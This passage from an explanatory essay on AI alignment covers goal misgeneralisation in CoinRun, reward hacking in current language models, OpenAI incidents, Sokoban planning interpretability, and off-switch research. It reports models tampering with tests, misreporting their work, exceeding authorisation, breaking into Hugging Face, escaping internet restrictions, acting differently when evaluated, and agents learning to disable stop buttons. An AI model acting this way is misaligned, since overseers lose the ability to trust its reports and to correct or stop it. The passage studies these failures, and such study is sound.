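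The delivery robot that kept breaking vases had a different problem. Its estimate was wrong for a route it had seldom tried, and a few more trips would have corrected that estimate. The CoinRun agent could have played another million levels with the coin at the end without getting any evidence that it had the wrong aim.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to distinguish a wrong aim from incompetence. They compare how well an agent's behaviour is explained by the pursuit of some goal and by a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably headed for the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

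#### Moving the coin during training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the CoinRun coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably in the test, and more random levels helped further. In the randomized levels, an agent gets 10 for stopping at the coin and nothing for running past it, so R and R′ no longer match. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

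Other tasks in Langosco and colleagues' study were less forgiving:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with cheese in a region around that corner | Cheese anywhere | Still relied on the corner unless the region was quite large |
| Maze with a yellow line as the target | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 runs) |
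| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The yellow line is the most difficult case because its designers might have wanted lines or yellow things, and their reward was compatible with both. They would have to notice this ambiguity before they could vary the right feature in training. The 2023 paper tries another approach, in which the agent keeps learning in the changed levels without receiving any reward there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

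#### Looking inside the agent

Perhaps people could infer a trained agent's aim from its own value estimates. Like DreamerV3, the CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

When the researchers built an end wall that the character could pass through, it ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. The critic's estimates had peaked just before the wall, which suggested that the agent was trying to reach it. The actor and the critic had learned different wrong aims, so anyone who used the critic to predict the agent's behaviour would have expected it to stop at the wall.

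#### Telling the two failures apart

An agent with a misspecified reward gets a high score, so someone had to watch the CoastRunners boat race to notice the problem. A misgeneralised goal leads to a low score, but in CoinRun this happened only after someone moved the coin. More varied race tracks wouldn't have helped the boat if circling still earned the most points, whereas the CoinRun agent needed different levels and no change to its reward.

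### Does it help to read a planner's goal?

A classical planner can also have the wrong standard of success. For a CoinRun level, an engineer might write either of these lines in PDDL:

```
(:goal (has-coin))
(:goal (at right-end))
```

With the first line, the planner will fetch the coin wherever the starting facts place it, because it computes a new plan for each level from the goal as written. With the second line, it will run past the coin as the trained agent did, but anyone who reads that line can see the mistake and replace it before the plan runs. CoinRun's designers could also read their reward, and it was correct, but they couldn't tell from it what the network had learned.

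CoastRunners is a harder test for the claim that a readable goal is a safeguard. OpenAI's researchers could have known that the points came from targets, and they still expected the agent to race. A planner with a perfect model of the game, told to maximise the score, would also have gone to the lagoon, without any training. To see the fault, a person has to combine the scoring rule with the positions of the targets and the time they take to reappear. Planners are designed to work out such combinations, and people are bad at it. The delivery robot's goal, to be at G, was just as easy to read, and it still led to a broken vase.

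Reading a goal catches mistakes in how it is written, such as the wrong object or a missing condition, but it may not reveal what the goal will lead to. An engineer can check that by reading the plan, where "circle the lagoon and hit the same three targets" would look odd. This works when plans are short and there is time to check them, which was not the case for Remote Agent. A trained agent has no plan to read, but designers can run it in a simulator, as OpenAI in effect did with the boat. The planner's advantage is therefore fairly small for misspecified goals. It is much larger for problems like CoinRun's, where running the agent in a simulator would have revealed no problem until someone thought of moving the coin.

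### Reward hacking in current models

Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where another program often scores the result. If the score depends on passing a set of tests, a model can score well either by writing working code or by tampering with the tests.

Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking* gives figures from 2025, but in a machine-written summary, so they call for some caution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 1–2% of task attempts. The rate was 43 times higher when the model could see the scoring function. Anthropic found that reward hacking in training could lead to wider misbehaviour, including sabotage in 12% of cases. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting, reduced this misbehaviour by 75–90%. It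 is meant to keep the model from associating hacking with misbehaving generally. The Anthropic result connects the two kinds of failure, since a flaw in the training reward affected behaviour in situations that the reward didn't cover.

Another secondary source, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), summarises a METR study of agents from February and March 2026, in which at least 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. This isn't directly comparable with the 1–2% for o3, which is a share of all attempts, but it suggests that a success rate on hard tasks can overstate what the agents can do without cheating.

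In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to work out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Many of the agents involved had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

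The incident could fit either pattern. Earlier training may have rewarded undetected cheating, as CoastRunners rewarded the boat for circling. Or it may have rewarded only honest work, but on tasks where satisfying the scorer always coincided with doing the task, as reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. An impossible task separates the two aims because cheating is the only way to satisfy the scorer.

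OpenAI then built a test to see whether models exceed their authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution was justified, because the UK AI Security Institute found in its simulations that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. As with KataGo's defences, a good result on one kind of test did not carry over to another.

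#### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

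Mint adds that GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved by being less "lazy" when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The designer of the delivery robot faced a similar choice in setting the penalty for breaking the vase, but could at least calculate the penalty at which the robot's behaviour would change.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for future versions. Nobody could correct the model by editing a line about authorisation. Withholding a release protects the public from the product, but not from what models do inside the company. The Hugging Face attack, for example, took place during an evaluation. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions during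 training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI's next release in the series was GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* is dated 17 November 2026, and the blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These results don't show whether further training repaired the faults OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1, because they compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra and not with the shelved model.

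Later tests by Gray Swan, a start-up that evaluates AI models, are more encouraging about reward hacking itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives these rates:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
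| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Differences this large suggest that training capable models doesn't inevitably produce reward hacking, and that developers can do a lot to reduce it. But the best figure covers only 25 scenarios, and OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that can tell a test from ordinary work could have learned to behave well only in tests, and a low rate in tests wouldn't rule that out.

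## The Sokoban agent: a network trained without a model that plans

Langosco and colleagues could not work out the CoinRun agent's aim from its value estimates. Other researchers have learned much more by looking inside a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network's designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure, but it appears to have learned to plan, and people can read much of its plan before it moves.

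### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull it or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, and if the corner isn't a target, the player can no longer finish the level. Other mistakes are harder to see. For example, a push that puts one box on a target may block the only way to another box.

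In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 such levels. It received a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, −1 for each box it pushed off one, and −0.01 for every step. Pushing a box onto a target and off again gave no net reward, so the agent couldn't gain reward by going in circles as the CoastRunners boat did. The training was model-free, with an actor and a critic like DreamerV3's but no world model.

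The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square. To update a square's numbers, the network combines them with those of the neighbouring squares and with a summary of the whole board. It goes through the layers three times before each move and keeps its memory for the next move. Information can therefore spread from square to square, which suits route-finding, but the designers did not specify what any of the numbers should mean.

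### Signs of planning in its behaviour

After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of levels it had not trained on. I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model, solved 84%, and a network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved 56%. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues also forced the network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute before the board changed. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

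Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, designed levels to test what the extra time was for. One box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target earns a quick reward but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the shortest length tested, their DRC agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three steps of extra time to solve at least half. This result would be expected if the agent's search had to move along the corridor before the blockage could affect its choice of first move.

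But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce similar behaviour. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by what an agent can do, whatever happens inside it. Bush and colleagues set a stricter test that requires the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple program that predicts some fact from a network's internal numbers by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. If the predictions are accurate, the network has probably already done the difficult part of computing that fact.

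For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would next push a box off it up, down, left or right, or never push one off it. Another set predicted the direction the agent would be moving in when it next stepped onto the square. The researchers recorded 3,000 games, labelled every square with what the agent later did there, and trained the probes on these labels. They then tested them on 1,000 new games.

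Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because the agent never pushes a box off most squares, and a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For the answer "up", P is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and R is the share of the true "up" squares that it finds. As a control, they trained identical probes on the picture of the board, without the network. The ranges below cover the four directions, for probes on the network's second layer:

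| What the probe receives | F1 for box pushes | F1 for the agent's own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Network's numbers for one square | 0.91–0.93 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Board contents of one square | 0–0.31 | 0–0.23 |
| Network's numbers for a 3×3 block | 0.93–0.94 | 0.86–0.87 |
| Board contents of a 3×3 block | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.35 |

The 3×3 control is the fairer one, since the contents of a single square reveal very little about what will happen there. Even compared with this control, predictions made from the network's numbers are far better than those made from the board.

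The network's plan seems to be like a map with arrows that show where a box on each square will go, but not when. It doesn't seem to be stored as a list of moves, as a classical planner's is, because probes for the agent's action two, three or more steps ahead did only slightly better than the control.

Bush and colleagues decoded this map after each round of computation to watch plans develop. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they met. In one level, the first plan took a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A longer route replaced this plan within a few rounds. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only some levels.

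Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found that probes could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent often walked in loops at the start of a level, and its decoded plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. The loops thus gave the agent time to compute before making a push it could not undo. When the researchers penalized standing still less than walking, the agent replaced some of the looping with standing still, but the total time it spent on the two stayed the same.

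### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network holds but never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the network's activations and checked whether its behaviour changed to match the edits.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference, it chose the short option. They then took the weights that a probe had learned for "never" and added them to the network's numbers for the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

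| Layer edited | Agent took the long path | Random control | Agent pushed the box the long way | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The rates at which random edits to the agent's path diverted it had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so some of these edits also diverted it quite often. Still, the results for the third layer are strong evidence that the network acts on the plan the probes decode.

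Edits could also improve the agent's play. Without extra time, the agent solved none of another 200 levels with a corridor it could block. Directly adding the missing part of the plan let it solve some of them, still without extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise kind of edit on hard levels from the standard collection. Changing the direction of a box worked in only 49.3% of cases on average. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions took effect without an obvious dead end. For the agent's own steps, the corresponding rates were 7.1% and 20.7%.

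The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Bush and colleagues' levels always offered a second route that worked, whereas an arbitrary change in a hard level often makes it unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network tended not to follow an edit that would leave a box stuck against a wall, and that it usually went back to a better plan when they stopped editing. This recovery helps if the edit was a mistake, but not if people want the agent to accept a longer route for a reason its reward leaves out, such as sparing a vase.

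### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out the mechanism from the network's weights. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 store planned paths. In a channel for "box goes right", for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

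The network builds a path in four stages, which overlap:

1. **Starting.** The network raises the numbers in the path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent itself.
2. **Extending.** If the "right" channel is high on one square, the weights raise it on the next square to the right, and so on. Other weights extend paths backwards from the targets. Weaker ones switch from one direction to another, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
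3. **Pruning.** Obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights that extend a path carry these back along it and erase its last few steps, which gives another path a chance to grow.
4. **Choosing.** Paths that conflict suppress each other, and the one with the highest numbers wins.

The weights in the second stage contain part of a world model. They encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, much as the delivery robot's action model has a line specifying that the robot is in the new cell after a move. An engineer wrote that line, while the network learned its rule during training because the rule helped it earn reward.

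This account also explains why thinking time helps. A path grows by a limited distance in each round of computation, so the far end of a long corridor can affect the first move only after several rounds.

The researchers tested their account by erasing the state that the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

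The account is incomplete. The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. Erasing the channels that store no paths also hurt the agent's performance somewhat, so the agent relies on more than the paths.

It is also uncertain whether the network searches as a planner does. Bush and colleagues think it does, because they saw it form plans, detect problems with them and replace them. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans, score them and pick the best. They could find no number that represented the value of a plan, and thinking time did not help most on the levels where an A* search had to examine the most states. The mechanism they described a year later could produce the revisions that Bush and colleagues saw without such scores, because a blocked path fades and another replaces it. Someone trying to predict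 the agent may therefore have no list of rejected alternatives to inspect.

### Does every capable agent need a world model?

The Sokoban network learned part of a world model without being trained to predict anything about the board. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent must learn a world model. Conant and Ashby made a similar claim in their 1970 good regulator theorem about anything that successfully controls a system.

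The new theorem concerns an agent that accepts many different goals, including goals with a long series of steps. For every goal ψ in this set, the agent's chance of success must be close to the best possible:

P(success at ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible chance of success at ψ).

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other.

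The proof recovers the world model by giving the agent chosen goals and watching what it does. Suppose we want to know how often the delivery robot breaks the vase when it drives through V. We offer the robot a choice of two goals for its next 100 trips through V: the vase breaks at most k times, or it breaks more than k times. Each goal requires a different first move, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. A nearly optimal robot has to choose the likelier goal, unless the two are almost equally likely. If the vase breaks on half of all trips, the robot will choose "more than k" when k is 30 and "at most k" when k is 70. The value of k at which it switches, divided by 100, estimates the probability that the vase breaks on a given trip. Longer series of trips and a smaller δ make the estimate more accurate. By repeating this for every state and action, we get a complete model of the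 environment without looking inside the agent.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that choose actions at random and see only part of the environment, and also to somewhat less general agents.

The theorem doesn't cover agents with a single narrow goal. A robot that only ever has to reach G can store the best move for each cell without storing where the other moves lead. The Sokoban agent also has one goal, and its mistakes can be irreversible, which violates the theorem's assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other. So the theorem doesn't explain why this network learned a model. The theorem is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's model was unreliable for unusual actions, because MuZero also had only one goal in each game.

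It also does not cover agents that handle only one-step goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, but not how likely that result is. It can choose correctly between two actions without knowing whether their chances of success are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

Even for a general agent, the theorem doesn't show where the model is inside the network, whether people could read it there, or whether the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't show what the agent will try to do when nobody gives it a goal.

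### How a decoded plan compares with a planner's plan

Anyone can read a classical planner's plan before the robot moves, but people can only estimate the Sokoban agent's plan with a probe. The estimate may be wrong because the probe misreads the network, or because the network changes its plan afterward. Bush and colleagues found that decoded plans often contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow, though most of these disappeared as the agent kept computing.

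Probes can also detect only what researchers think to look for. Bush and colleagues correctly guessed that the plan would consist of directions for individual squares. Their labels came from the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels, so a probe may be less reliable in unusual situations, where a warning would be most useful. For instance, in some levels from which the researchers had removed the agent's figure, the decoded plan connected the boxes to the targets and then disappeared for no known reason.

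Correcting the network is also less dependable than correcting a hand-written action model, where one extra precondition keeps every plan out of V for as long as it remains. Bush and colleagues had to repeat their "never" edit at every step, and even their most successful edits to box routes failed in about a fifth of cases. Editing the path channels directly works somewhat better. By the more lenient count, it changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases for box movements and 53.2% for the agent's own movements.

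Still, a plan decoded with some errors is much better than none. Taufeeque and colleagues hope this kind of work will help detect misgeneralised goals. If the CoinRun agent's designers had tested it in a level where the coin had moved, a probe showing its planned path running past the coin could have warned them.

There is less evidence from other agents. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in DRC networks of other shapes, in a network without recurrent memory, and, in preliminary tests, in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They also cite 2024 work by Jenner and colleagues, who found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead. Bush and colleagues say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment is still an open question.

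Taufeeque and colleagues' network has 1.29 million parameters, while large language models have billions. Plans are also unusually easy to look for in Sokoban, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and every route has an obvious beginning and end. An agent that writes software has no such grid, so researchers would first have to work out what its plans consist of.

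## Off-switch experiments: what interruption does to learners and planners

Researchers had to work out how the Sokoban network stores its plan before they could edit it. Stopping an agent is a cruder correction, but it requires only a working control. Ground controllers, for example, could shut down Remote Agent with a single command. But an agent that learns while people interrupt it may learn to avoid the interruptions, and a planner may plan around them.

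### Interruptions that distort learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. The interventions changed the task even though the reward was correct. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

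Orseau and Armstrong start by changing what the stop button does. It temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as "stand still" or "step back from the cliff". If the agent's own policy π picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), an agent with a button picks it with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s).

Here π_INT is the replacement policy, I(s) indicates whether someone wants to interrupt the agent in state s, and θ is the chance that the button then takes effect.

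An agent is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions and any replacement policy, θ can rise towards 1 while the agent's own policy approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. The agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek the button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

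This scheme keeps θ below 1, so the button sometimes fails by design. Otherwise, an operator who stopped the robot every time it approached a certain door would prevent it from ever learning what was behind the door. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, θ is 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state. The button then fails one time in ten after 100 visits and one time in a hundred after 10,000. Designers can make failures rarer from the start, but the agent will then explore more slowly.

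### One step of Q-learning and one of Sarsa

Where Q-learning's update uses the value of the best next action, Sarsa uses the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes in the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)].

Sarsa is named after what its update uses: state, action, reward, state, action. If an operator forces the next action, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate.

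Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses a small world that we can picture as two rooms. In the first room, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the robot there, while action a earns 1 and takes it to the second room. In the second room, action a earns 1 again, but an interruption can force the robot to take action b, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, always choosing action a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing action b in the first room is worth 1.8. If the interruption works at least half the time, always choosing action a is worth at most 1.75.

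Suppose that the robot has already learned the correct values for a world without interruptions. In the first room, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1.9 (0.9 now and half of 2 afterwards). In the second room, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1. The robot takes a in the first room, earns 1, and arrives in the second room, where an operator forces it to take b. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for taking a in the first room becomes:

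- Q-learning: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2
- Sarsa: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.75

The Q-learner's estimate hasn't changed. The Sarsa robot now prefers b, which it estimates at 1.9, and will stay out of the room where people can interrupt it. With a lower learning rate, this change would take several interruptions.

Sarsa is easy to fix. Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe-Sarsa, draws the next action a′ in its update from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced action. The robot above would almost always draw action a, so its estimate would stay at 2.

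#### Conditions of the result

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa require much the same conditions as Q-learning's ordinary convergence guarantee. They also require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that its exploration fades, but slowly enough that it still tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions.

These conditions matter in practice because interruptions also change what the agent experiences. If an operator often stopped the delivery robot on the long route, the robot would collect less evidence about that route and could keep underestimating its value. Interruptions don't affect what Q-learning learns in the limit, but they may still affect what it has learned after a thousand deliveries.

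Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker, average-case version for an agent that no real computer could run. The agent plans with the first model on a fixed list that fits everything it has seen, sometimes explores at random, and learns to act well in any deterministic environment a program can describe. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. They leave open whether every learning algorithm can be made safe in this way, and mention methods that adjust a policy directly as a doubtful case.

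People sometimes want an agent to prepare for an interruption rather than act as if none will come. If operators shut a robot down at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down whatever it is carrying by 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turns the question into a test for any reinforcement-learning agent. The agent crosses a small warehouse to reach a goal, earning 50 points for arriving and losing one point for every step. The direct route runs through a narrow corridor with an interruption tile. In half of all episodes, the tile holds the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100, and the agent keeps losing a point per step. A button elsewhere in the warehouse disables the tile, but pressing it requires a detour.

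*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, gives the length of the two routes as 8 and 12 steps. An uninterrupted agent scores 42 on the direct route and 38 with the detour. An interrupted agent scores −100, so the direct route averages (42 − 100) / 2 = −29, while the detour reliably earns 38. Pressing the button therefore maximises the agent's average reward. Leike and colleagues didn't want the agent to press it, so they also measured the agent with a hidden performance score that counts only uninterrupted episodes, where the direct route is better by 4 points.

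The experiment compared two algorithms, each trained for a million steps. A2C is on-policy like Sarsa, so it learns the value of what it actually does. Rainbow, an extension of DQN, learns off-policy like Q-learning. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow went straight for the goal despite the risk of interruption, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

Rainbow's result depended on a small change that Leike and colleagues had to make to the program. When the tile took control, it replaced the agent's chosen action, "left", with "up", and the agent stayed where it was. The change made Rainbow record "up", so it learned that going up from that tile leads nowhere, which is harmless. If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left often fails there and given the corridor a lower value. Interruptions don't affect what Q-learning learns to prefer only if they appear in its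 data as different actions. If they appear as changes in how the world responds, it learns to avoid them like any other obstacle.

The same indifference was a weakness in another of their grids, where an agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and struggles to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because its estimates left out these random moves, just as they leave out forced actions, and were based on walking straight to the gold afterwards. When Sarsa's update rule replaced Q-learning's, Rainbow learned to leave the whisky alone.

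### A planner with a stop button

Suppose a classical planner has to move a robot along a corridor from cell C0 to cell C4, which takes four moves. An operator will press a stop button after the third move, when the robot reaches C3.

If the action model contains only cells and moves, the planner returns a plan of four moves. The robot makes three of them, the operator presses the button, and the robot stops. The planner does nothing to prevent this because nothing in its model represents the button.

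An engineer might then add the button so that the model predicts more accurately what will happen:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (link ?from ?to)
                     (not (stopped)))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))
               (when (and (watched ?to) (button-works))
                     (stopped))))

(:action disable-button
  :precondition (and (button-works) (not (stopped)))
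  :effect (not (button-works)))
```

The word "when" introduces an effect that occurs only under a condition. Here, the robot stops on entering a watched cell if the button works. At the start, C3 is watched and the button works. The goal is still to be at C4.

The four-move plan no longer works, because the robot is stopped at C3 and can't act from there. Every plan that reaches C4 has to disable the button first. Breadth-first search will return one of the shortest plans, which have five actions and differ only in whether the robot disables the button at C0, C1 or C2. The planner has no drive to preserve itself, and its goal doesn't mention the button. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The methods for reducing side effects wouldn't help, because they choose among plans that reach the goal, and all of those disable the button.

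The engineer can stop the robot from disabling the button by deleting the second action. The planner then searches all the reachable states, C0, C1, C2 and C3, and reports that no plan exists. The robot therefore doesn't set out, although the operator might have been happy for it to make the first three moves.

Another option is to change the goal to "at C4 or stopped", so that being stopped counts as success. The planner now leaves the button alone, because three moves to C3 are enough. But if the robot could press the button itself, the planner would seek interruption instead of avoiding it, because the shortest plan would be to press the button at C0 and never move.

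So a planner with a hand-written model defers to the operator only where someone has written the model to make it do so. As with the vase, a ban covers only the action it names. If the building had a second corridor that bypassed C3, the planner would take it, however long it was, and the operator would never get the chance to press stop.

### The off-switch game

The planner treats the operator as an obstacle because its goal is fixed, and nothing the operator does can count as evidence that the goal is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be negative. It has three choices:

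- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.75 to U being 8 and 0.25 to U being −12. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 12 = 3. If the person knows the true value and decides rationally, they will block the action whenever it would do harm. Leaving the off switch working and waiting for the person's decision therefore has an expected value of 0.75 × 8 = 6, which is 3 more than acting at once.

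In general, let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

that is, the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative.

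People make mistakes, which weakens the result. If the person makes the wrong choice a tenth of the time, waiting in the example is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 3 = 5.1, still well above 3. The robot would do better to act at once only if the person were wrong more than a third of the time. But a robot that is certain U is 8 gains nothing from waiting, and even a small risk of a mistaken stop gives it a reason to disable the switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the exact condition for waiting to be the best choice is

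σ² E[π′(U)] > |μ| Pr(C).

The slope π′(U) measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The left side is large when the robot is uncertain and the person is discerning. The right side is the robot's expected loss if it were switched off at random.

A robot should not always defer to people. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. In their simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more but was less useful, and this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

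*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model where the robot learns a person's preferences from what they communicate. The robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

#### When the robot's uncertainty is wrong

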